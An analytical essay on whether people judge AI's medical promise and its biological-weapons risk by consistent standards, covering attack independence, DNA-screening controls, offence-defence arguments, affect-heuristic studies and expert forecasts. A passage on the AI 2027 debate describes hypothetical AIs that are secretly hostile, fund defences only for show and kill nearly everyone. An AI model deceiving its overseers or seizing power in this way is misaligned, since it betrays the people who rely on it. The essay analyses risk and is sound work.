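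The other weakness of the 9.5% figure is that it assumes the tries are independent. Suppose instead that all 100,000 machines contain the same part, which has a 1% chance of being faulty. If the part is sound, no machine catches fire. If it is faulty, each machine has a one in 10,000 chance of catching fire in a year, which means ten fires on average. The average risk per machine is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one fire drops from 9.5% to about 1%.

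Would-be attackers, too, face the same laboratory difficulties as one another and use the same few AI models. Whatever stops one will probably stop most of the others, so treating their attempts as independent overstates the chance that at least one succeeds. But anything that removes a shared obstacle removes it for all of them at once. Attackers also imitate each other, as Amodei's remarks about fashions in mass murder suggest. Critics are therefore right that the attempts aren't independent. Most years are safer than a calculation assuming independence implies, but the worst years are more dangerous.

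### Controls on models and materials

A hospital scientist can prove their identity and what they are working on, but an attacker would run a serious risk by trying to. Controls based on identity should therefore hold back attackers more than researchers, which favours medicine. Controls based on the subject of the question work less well, as the first filter on Fable 5 showed.

Manheim has suggested leaving the microbiology of infectious disease out of AI models' training data. He told Transformer that this would make models less useful for some research but very hard to misuse, and he suspects the trade is worth it. Cancer researchers would lose little, but the models would be less useful to people who study infections, including those who develop vaccines against the diseases an attacker might use.

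One objection is that controls work only where developers use them. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that even if the leading developer's safeguards hold, at least one competitor's probably won't. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's worry that companies could drop their filters to save money. Mowshowitz doesn't believe any filter can stop a determined expert, but thinks that making misuse annoying enough works for now, because most bad actors give up easily. Attacks are rare for the same reason, so anyone who relies on both their rarity and filters is partly counting the same protection twice.

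United States law still didn't require anyone to screen orders for synthetic DNA in February 2026, when Transformer described the attempts to change that. President Biden's order of October 2023 would have required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. President Trump cancelled it and issued another that would have covered other researchers too, but the deadline for the new rules passed without any. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require screening. Manheim said that the vast majority of useful measures have nothing to do with AI. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) lists both safeguards on models and better enforcement of existing rules on materials and equipment.

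Anyone who expects little harm because controls will hold is predicting politics as well as biology, and can't easily oppose those controls. Rules on materials suit supporters of open models best, because these rules apply whichever model the buyer used and the buyer can't disable them.

### Whether better medicine brings better defence

An AI that transformed medicine would also change how much damage a biological attack could do, because vaccines, tests and treatments help limit that damage. The comparison so far has left out this effect by treating medicine and harm as separate.

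Aveggio and colleagues think that attackers currently have the advantage. As Turner reports it, their argument has four parts:

- A disease spreads faster than people can develop, approve and distribute a vaccine.
- An attack might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the defences cost billions.
- There are more than 1,500 known human pathogens. An attacker needs one, and defenders have to prepare for all of them.
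- Attackers can fail and try again, while a single failure of defence could be a catastrophe.

The comparison of costs overstates the attacker's advantage. It omits what an attacker spends on failed attempts and on staying hidden, and it counts the full cost of vaccines and cleaner air as defence spending, although both would also protect people from ordinary flu. The third point applies only to defences that target one disease at a time. Turner recommends investing in broad defences, such as cleaning the air and surfaces, which work even if nobody has identified the pathogen.

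*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* objects to the idea that biology favours one side. The essay defines the balance as the cost of an attack divided by the cost of stopping it, so 3:1 favours the defender. That ratio depends on who is attacking whom, and why. In the essay's invented example, a country's walls might protect it from one neighbour but increase the danger from another, which has biological weapons but has never used them for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear. Olvera gives the same fear as one reason attacks are rare, so defences that only one government has could weaken a restraint on that government or its rivals. This concern applies to states but hardly at all to a lone attacker.

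#### Buterin's argument

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the boldest case for defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). It criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's bad ending, a hostile AI kills nearly everybody with biological weapons in 2030, even though cancer and ageing have been cured by 2029. Buterin considers this inconsistent because the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everybody else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it is today.

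He then lists possible defenses. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. A person with measles, about the most contagious disease known, infects between 12 and 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would bring that number to 1 or below, and outbreaks would die out. He thinks much better results are possible. He also thinks that even a fair chance of failure would deter an AI from attacking if it already had a strong position to lose.

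These are rough guesses, and they assume that everybody has the protection. If each measure covered only half of the occasions when people infect each other, the factor of 4 would shrink to 1.6, because half of the transmission would continue as before and the other half would fall to a quarter (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6). The other two factors would shrink to 1.5 and 1.2, and if the three measures overlapped at random, the combined factor would be about 2.9 instead of 18. That would stop seasonal flu but not measles. So the argument depends at least as much on how widely people install the defences as on how good the defences are.

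Buterin expects lamps and filters to be widely used because, in the scenario, the strongest AI covers fields with factories by 2030. If it can do that, he argues, the second strongest can install them in our buildings. He concedes that a biological war waged by AI would still be extremely dangerous. He also says his argument holds only if the hostile AI doesn't control every country's security forces, can't disable all the defences by hacking, and can't persuade people that they don't need any.

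Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that all the most advanced AIs in the scenario are secretly hostile, so nobody trustworthy would be left to build the defences. The AIs could visibly fund some defensive projects for show while neglecting the ones that would stop them. He also fears that friendly AIs would lose if they were six months behind. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, replied that installing equipment in buildings takes years, so a six-month delay matters little. Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that defenders have a better chance if AI advances more slowly.

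Most of this dispute is about AI attacking people. When the attacker is a person with an AI model, Kokotajlo's main objection no longer applies, because the AIs that design drugs for companies would presumably also work for a health ministry. Buterin's point is strongest in this case. Anyone who expects AI to cure cancer should also expect it to be able to design good defences.

However, being able to design defences doesn't mean that anyone will install them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, asked in the same discussion why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before such cases appeared. He doubts that societies prepare in advance, or even that they learn much from a first disaster. Recent American policy supports his doubts. Transformer reports that the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the health department's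 staff in 2025, and Mowshowitz complains that hardly anybody is working on air purification. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) urges the government to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics and treatments, but this is still only advice.

The difference is partly financial. A company that cures a cancer can sell the treatment to patients and insurers, but nobody pays much to prevent an epidemic. Good defences could therefore go undeveloped for lack of revenue, as good new antibiotics do, even if AI produces many profitable drugs.

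Buterin's charge of inconsistency still holds in a narrower form. People should assume that new treatments and protections such as clean air will be adopted at the same speed, unless they have a particular reason not to, such as a lack of paying customers for clean air. Somebody who expects new treatments to reach everyone within a few years can't say that clean air will take decades simply because institutions are slow.

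#### Worse before better

The essay on extinction risk responds to a related argument, that the world should hurry towards superintelligence because it could protect people from engineered diseases. The essay accepts that superintelligence might do this, but predicts that AI will increase the danger first. Even if every model refused to help with weapons, AI would speed up biology as a whole, and some of the new knowledge would be dangerous. If humanity would otherwise learn how to cause its own extinction within a century, and AI makes a century of progress possible in ten years, humanity would have that knowledge by 2036.

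The author grants that the risk in 2036 might be no higher than it would have been in 2126 without AI. If a century's worth of biology carries a 10% risk of disaster, spread evenly over the discoveries, doing it all in a decade raises the yearly risk from about 0.1% to about 1%, but the total is still 10%. The faster pace does leave less time to notice a danger and respond to it. One reader objected that this assumes AI speeds up research but not the management of research. Another thought that developers and governments could steer AI towards monitoring and defence, which could provide a lot more time, though not an unlimited amount.

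The author also says that the balance between attack and defence doesn't matter here, because new knowledge raises the chance of extinction from zero to something above zero. That conclusion is hasty, because the chance could be one in ten or one in a billion, and it depends a lot on how good the defences are.

Some theory supports the idea that things get worse before they get better. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, uses simple models of invasions and cyberattacks to show that when both sides invest more, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later. To see why, suppose a program has five flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender has missed.

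| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 99% | 5% |

Better tools for finding flaws mostly help attackers at first, but eventually defenders find almost every flaw. AI could bring about this shift quickly in computer security, because a developer can send a repair to millions of machines in a day. Biology may not go through the same shift at all, and if it does, the final stage will be much slower, because repairs have to reach people's bodies and buildings. In that case, AI could be good for health in the long run but still bring some dangerous years first, which is close to what Amodei expects.

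### What each difference can justify

The last column of the table gives the combination of beliefs that each difference would support if it were the only one that mattered. People can weigh the rows differently without being inconsistent, but it is harder to justify considering only the rows that support their conclusion.

| Difference | Which way it cuts | Beliefs it can justify |
|---|---|---|
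| Many cures need unknown biology, while some dangers already exist | Towards harm, except for entirely new threats | Slow cures, serious danger |
| Drugs need proof of safety and effect | Towards harm, though untested weapons often fail | Slow cures, serious danger |
| Drug companies work openly and attackers must hide | Towards medicine, except against states | Large benefits, small danger |
| One success among many attackers is enough | Towards harm | Serious danger, whatever happens in medicine |
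| Attackers are rare and face the same obstacles | Towards medicine in most years, with worse bad years | Large benefits, small danger |
| Controls can tell known researchers from strangers | Towards medicine, where the controls exist | Large benefits, small danger |
| Disease spreads faster than people can respond | Towards harm | Large benefits and serious danger, at least for some years |
| Better medicine also improves defence | Towards medicine, if people install the defences | Large benefits, with danger that later falls |

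## Whether people's judgements of risk and benefit bend each other

People choose which differences between curing disease and causing harm to talk about. Someone who likes AI can dwell on how hard it is for an attacker to hide, while someone who dislikes it can dwell on how long drug trials take. Both points are true, but emphasizing one lets each person reach the view that suits them. Psychologists had studied this tendency for decades before people began to worry about language models.

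### Liking and disliking a technology

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that the riskier people thought an activity or technology was, the less benefit they saw in it. In reality, useful technologies ought, if anything, to be riskier than useless ones, because societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and do no good. Alhakami and Slovic linked the pattern in people's judgements to their overall opinion of the technology. Somebody asked about the risks or benefits of nuclear power may partly be answering an easier question, whether they like nuclear power.

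Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested this idea in two experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. ("Affect" is the psychologists' word for a feeling that something is good or bad.) In the first, 54 psychology students in Australia rated 23 things, from bicycles to chemical plants, for risk and for benefit. About half had only five seconds for each rating. People with less time to think should rely more on liking, so the hurried students should show a stronger inverse relationship between risk and benefit. The correlation within each person's ratings averaged −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the rest, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. A correlation of −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and 0 would be none.

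Those figures compare one person's ratings of many technologies. For AI, it matters more whether people who rate a single technology as more beneficial also rate it as less risky. In the same data, the correlation between different people's risk and benefit ratings of the same item averaged −0.37 across the 23 items for the hurried students, but only −0.12 for those with unlimited time. For nuclear power, the correlations were −0.30 and −0.07. Among the unhurried students, the inverse relationship was statistically significant only for cars and mobile phones, though with 26 people in the group, a modest relationship would be easy to miss.

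So liking or disliking AI may explain much of what people post about it within seconds of reading a headline. It may explain less of what they write in a long essay, though people can also use a long essay to defend a first impression.

In the second experiment, more than 200 American students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and then rated them again. Students who read that nuclear power was fairly safe lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text hadn't mentioned benefits. However, the texts changed the intended rating in only half of all cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time, and otherwise did not change.

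Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain:

| What people read | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change, on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
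| The benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

The prediction held in every row but the last. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of low benefits may not provoke much feeling, or that people realise useless things are rarely very dangerous. They also point out that neither team showed that feelings cause the effect. People might take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

Nobody seems to have run this experiment with texts about AI's medical benefits and biological weapons risk. If people responded as they did to nuclear power, a frightening article about weapons would make them expect fewer cures, and an exciting article about cures would make them worry less about weapons. An essay like Javorsky's, which explains why cures will come slowly, would not make them more afraid of an attack.

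### Reading mixed evidence

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), the best-known study of biased reading, recruited 48 undergraduates with strong opinions on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so that neither finding always had the better method.

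On a scale from −8 to 8 for how well each study was conducted, supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. Both groups then said the evidence had strengthened their original view.

The finding that people rate research more highly when it supports their view has held up better than the finding that mixed evidence strengthens their views. Lord and colleagues asked students how far their opinions had moved, instead of measuring the opinions before and after, and had no control group. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes drives people further apart, but not often. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the death penalty study and again found that people gave higher ratings to research that supported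 their view. But when they randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they had read. They found no backlash in any of their three experiments.

A person can therefore disparage a study and still learn from it. Discounting an unwelcome study can also be reasonable, because someone with good independent grounds for a belief should be suspicious of a result that contradicts it, just as a physicist should be suspicious of a perpetual motion machine. The standard becomes unequal when the person objects to a method only if they dislike the result. For example, someone who dismisses the Active Site trial because its main result depended on nine people can't consistently rely on a Phase II success rate that comes from ten drugs.

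Researchers also used that trial to study how people change their minds about biological risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the trial's results came out, all of them estimated the chance that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage.

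Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates moved closer together, whereas the death penalty students had reported moving further apart. But the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, which would bring their estimates closer anyway, and people who agree to make forecasts for a research institute are probably less committed to a side than people who write manifestos.

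The virologists overestimated beginners, though one might expect professional pride to make specialists underestimate them. The median virologist thought that 30% of beginners would complete the core tasks with only the internet, and 40% with AI. The superforecasters' medians were about 8% and 16%, and the true figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists' main error was about beginners rather than AI, since they expected a smaller relative gain from AI than the superforecasters did. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work was to learn. Since there were only 17 virologists, the gap between the groups could also be chance.

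### A test for beliefs about AI

The psychology suggests a way to tell whether people's views on cures and weapons follow from what they think AI can do or from how much they like it. Suppose that each person has an opinion *c* of how capable AI is and a liking *a* for it. Thinking AI capable raises both the benefit and the risk that a person expects, while liking it raises the benefit and lowers the risk:

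B = c + a, and R = c − a.

The covariance of B and R, which shows whether they rise and fall together across a population, is then

Cov(B, R) = Var(c) − Var(a).

If people differ more in how capable they think AI is (*c*) than in how much they like it (*a*), those who expect more cures will also expect more danger. They will expect less danger if people differ more in liking. When *c* and *a* are uncorrelated, the correlation between expected cures and expected danger is +0.5 if *c* has three times the variance of *a*, and −0.5 if *a* has three times the variance of *c*. It is zero if the variances are equal, so finding no correlation wouldn't show that liking plays no part.

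Of the writers covered so far, Amodei and eurydicelives fit the first pattern, since Amodei expects a lot of both benefit and risk and eurydicelives expects little of either. Air Street Press and the Future of Life Institute fit the second. But writers get noticed for striking views, so we can't infer from a handful of them what people in general believe.

A negative correlation wouldn't prove motivated asymmetry either, because people's feelings about AI may result from their forecasts. Someone who has concluded on good evidence that AI will bring few cures and many dangers will naturally dislike it. The model also leaves out beliefs that affect only one forecast, such as how long clinical trials take or how good the police are. These beliefs can make a person's two forecasts differ for sound reasons, and they push the correlation towards zero.

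### What surveys and forecasts show

No published survey seems to have asked the same people how much AI will help medicine and how much it will help make biological weapons, and reported how their two answers correlate. Richard Moulange said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he didn't know of any regular survey even of how much AI is helping top scientists. He thought such a survey would be useful in itself and as a hint of how much AI might help someone malicious.

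The danger has been forecast better than the benefits. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* announced what it called the largest study of expert views on language models and biological weapons, with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%, assuming language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

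Models have since met that condition about the test. Moulange said that the best human teams scored around 40% on the Virology Capabilities Test and that OpenAI's o3 scored about 45% in early 2025. Yet the institute's other group, which saw the Active Site results, put the risk at 0.2%. The two groups contained different people and answered slightly different questions, so the difference between their estimates isn't a change of mind. The estimates are much closer if AI is assumed to be of practical use. When Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a new trial in which half of the beginners with AI completed the core tasks, the median estimate of the risk was 1.3%. Whether an estimate is low or high seems to depend on whether forecasters take a high test score to mean that a person with the model could do the work.

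Forecasters have also made opposite mistakes about different kinds of task. They overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, but Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected. If forecasters were exaggerating or playing down AI's powers to suit themselves, we would expect their errors to run in one direction. The errors instead fit the difference between work on a computer, where forecasters underestimated AI, and work by hand, where they overestimated it.

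*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey of 339 experts, would be a good place to run the missing test. Its organisers could ask each expert how likely a particular medical advance is by 2035, how likely an AI-assisted attack is by then, and how capable AI will be. The third answer would help to separate the effect of liking AI from the effect of opinions about its capability.

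Public surveys come closer to testing whether judgements of risk and benefit affect each other, but they mostly cover jobs. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 84% of AI experts expected AI to have a good effect on medical care, compared with 44% of American adults. The experts were also far more hopeful about jobs and the economy. This may be because they like AI more or because they know more about it, and comparing the two groups can't separate these explanations.

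*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports survey answers from 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults (sample sizes from Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*). Over half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This is consistent with people reasoning from capability to consequences. But the step from a good protein design to an epidemic is longer than the step from "AI can do my job" to "people will lose their jobs".

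Anthropic's other surveys give mixed evidence on whether people who use AI more, or benefit more from it, also fear it more. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), the Claude users who reported the largest speedups worried most about AI taking people's jobs. But in the first Anthropic Public Record survey, which covered nearly 52,000 Americans, 54% of those who used AI daily at work feared job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it (Anthropic, 2026).

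Both results could be right. People who dislike AI are less likely to use it, so comparing users with non-users partly compares people who like AI with people who don't. Among people who already use it, a large speedup mainly shows them what AI can do. The same person's judgement can depend on both how they feel about AI and what they have seen it do. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes hope and alarm more as a tension within each person than as a division between camps, though everyone interviewed had chosen to use Claude and to be interviewed by an AI.

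The Public Record survey also found that 48% of Americans ranked curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI. People can hope for a cure without expecting one, but such hopes can lead to wishful thinking, and they give the companies a strong reason to keep talking about cancer.

### Who gains from being believed

AI companies gain when people think their products are powerful, and both beliefs imply that. A model that could cure cancer or start an epidemic sounds like a good investment, so critics often call the warnings marketing, though the warnings also frighten people. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI companies were already worried that the public disliked AI, and unsure how to explain its benefits, before Anthropic insiders publicly issued new warnings that it could end humanity this decade. A company could still gain with investors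 what it loses with the public. But if critics treat warnings as marketing and reassurances as attempts to avoid regulation, they can accuse a company of self-interest whatever it says, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe it.

Developers of open models gain from light rules, so the reassuring conclusion of *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review by Peppin and colleagues, suited Mistral AI and Cohere. Both companies publish model weights, and their staff helped to write the review. But researchers from Stanford, MIT, Cambridge and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also contributed, and the review's criticism of other studies' methods was largely fair. People at SecureBio had made much the same criticisms of their own organisation's hackathon a year earlier, even though they had the opposite interest.

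Biologists who want to use the best models gain from light rules too, as Cremieux's guest plainly would. Biosecurity researchers have the opposite incentive, since few funders would pay them to study a danger nobody believed in. Campaigners against superintelligence gain if people stop believing in the cures that are supposed to justify building it.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours, disclosed a personal tie at the start of his interview with Moulange. He said that his wife was Moulange's colleague and had probably co-written some of the papers they would discuss. Disclosing such a tie is the right way to handle it, because listeners can then take it into account.

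People's beliefs also often come before their interests. A person who thinks AI will cure diseases may found a drug company, and one who thinks it will cause an epidemic may join a biosecurity group. After a few years, each has a salary that depends on a belief they already held. A few people also hold beliefs that go against their own wishes. Javorsky, who lost her father to cancer, and the AI professor in The Atlantic, who may well get it, both have strong personal reasons to want AI to find cures quickly, but neither wants the companies to rush ahead.

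Ignorance, rather than motive, could also explain why someone judges AI's medical benefits and its biological weapons risk by different standards. Moulange says he still meets security experts who are certain that AI can never overcome the need for tacit knowledge. When he asks them about the Virology Capabilities Test, they haven't heard of it. Such a person may follow news about AI and medicine closely and apply an unequal standard without wanting anything in particular to be true.

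### What it costs to act on a belief

Actions that cost money can be better evidence of sincerity than statements. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons, though no law required them. Amodei writes that they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and that this cuts into its profits.

How much this shows depends on whether an insincere company would have done the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company which truly fears misuse has a 90% chance of paying for such filters, and a company which only wants to look responsible has a 45% chance. Someone who began by thinking both kinds of company equally likely should now put the chance of sincerity at

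0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.45) = 67%.

If the merely image-conscious company would pay 80% of the time, the answer drops to 53%, and the filters are almost no evidence. There are plenty of other reasons to pay, since filters make a scandal less likely, reassure business customers and help recruit staff who care about safety. The 5% figure also comes from Anthropic itself.

The broad block on biology questions in Claude Fable 5 is stronger evidence that the company believes the danger is real, because it annoyed the researchers to whom the company was trying to sell a drug discovery tool. It is hard to see why the company would do that, even for a few months, if it privately thought the danger was invented.

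The same reasoning applies to hopes. Investors in AI drug companies are acting as if they believe that AI can find medicines, and so is Insilico, which is running a year-long Phase III trial. An open-model developer that is sure its model gives attackers no help could show it by agreeing to pay for the damage if it turned out to be wrong, since it would expect that promise to cost almost nothing.

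None of this shows that a belief is true. Aum Shinrikyo was sincere, and spent a great deal of money.

### Why an interest doesn't refute an argument

A source's interest in a claim matters most when readers can't check the claim themselves. Anthropic says that its unpublished tests found significant uplift, and outsiders can't check most of them, so it is reasonable to ask what the company gains by saying so. Hong and colleagues published the Active Site trial's design, its numbers and the width of its intervals, so a reader can find its weak points without knowing who paid for it. Javorsky's argument that a five-year trial takes five years can also be judged without knowing its source, and would be just as good if an AI company had made it.

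Interests can still affect which true things people publish. A drug company announces its successes sooner than its failures, and a biosecurity group has little reason to publicise a hackathon where nothing alarming happened. So when an author has a stake in the conclusion, it is more useful to check for omissions than to assume the claims are false.

### Questions to put to any author

The most useful question is whether the argument would still convince if the words "cure" and "weapon" changed places.

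| Argument | With the words exchanged | What the exchange reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-designed drug has full approval, so talk of AI cures is hype. | Nobody has reported an AI-assisted biological attack, so talk of AI weapons is hype. | Many companies are trying to make drugs and few people are trying to attack, so the lack of a drug is the more telling of the two. |
| AI outscores virologists on a test, so an amateur with AI could make a weapon. | AI outscores virologists on a test, so an amateur with AI could make a cure. | Hardly anyone would accept the second version. Both leave out the laboratory work. |
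| Clinical trials take years, so AI cures will come slowly. | Clinical trials take years, so AI weapons will come slowly. | The second version fails for a good reason, since attackers don't run clinical trials. |

As the last row shows, an argument can fail the exchange and still be sound. Failing only shows where the author needs to name a difference between the two tasks, so that the reader can judge whether it is real and large enough. If the author names none, the argument may rest only on the author's preference for its conclusion.

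A few other questions help:

- Is the author describing the same AI, in the same year, when writing about cures and about weapons?
- What result would change the author's mind, and did they say so before it came in? The forecasters in the Active Site survey did this for a future trial. If 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. Air Street Press also listed what would persuade it, which is more than most writers on either side have done.
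- Does the author know the best evidence against them? Someone who says that AI can't help with practical problems should at least have an answer to the virology test, and someone who says that it can should have an answer to the 73 beginners who had AI and still failed.
- Does the evidence come from something a reader can check, or from the author's word? If it is the author's word, it matters who pays them.
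- What probability would the author give for each belief? A writer who dates the cure for cancer to within five years, but says only that fears of weapons are "overblown", has given one forecast and one adjective.
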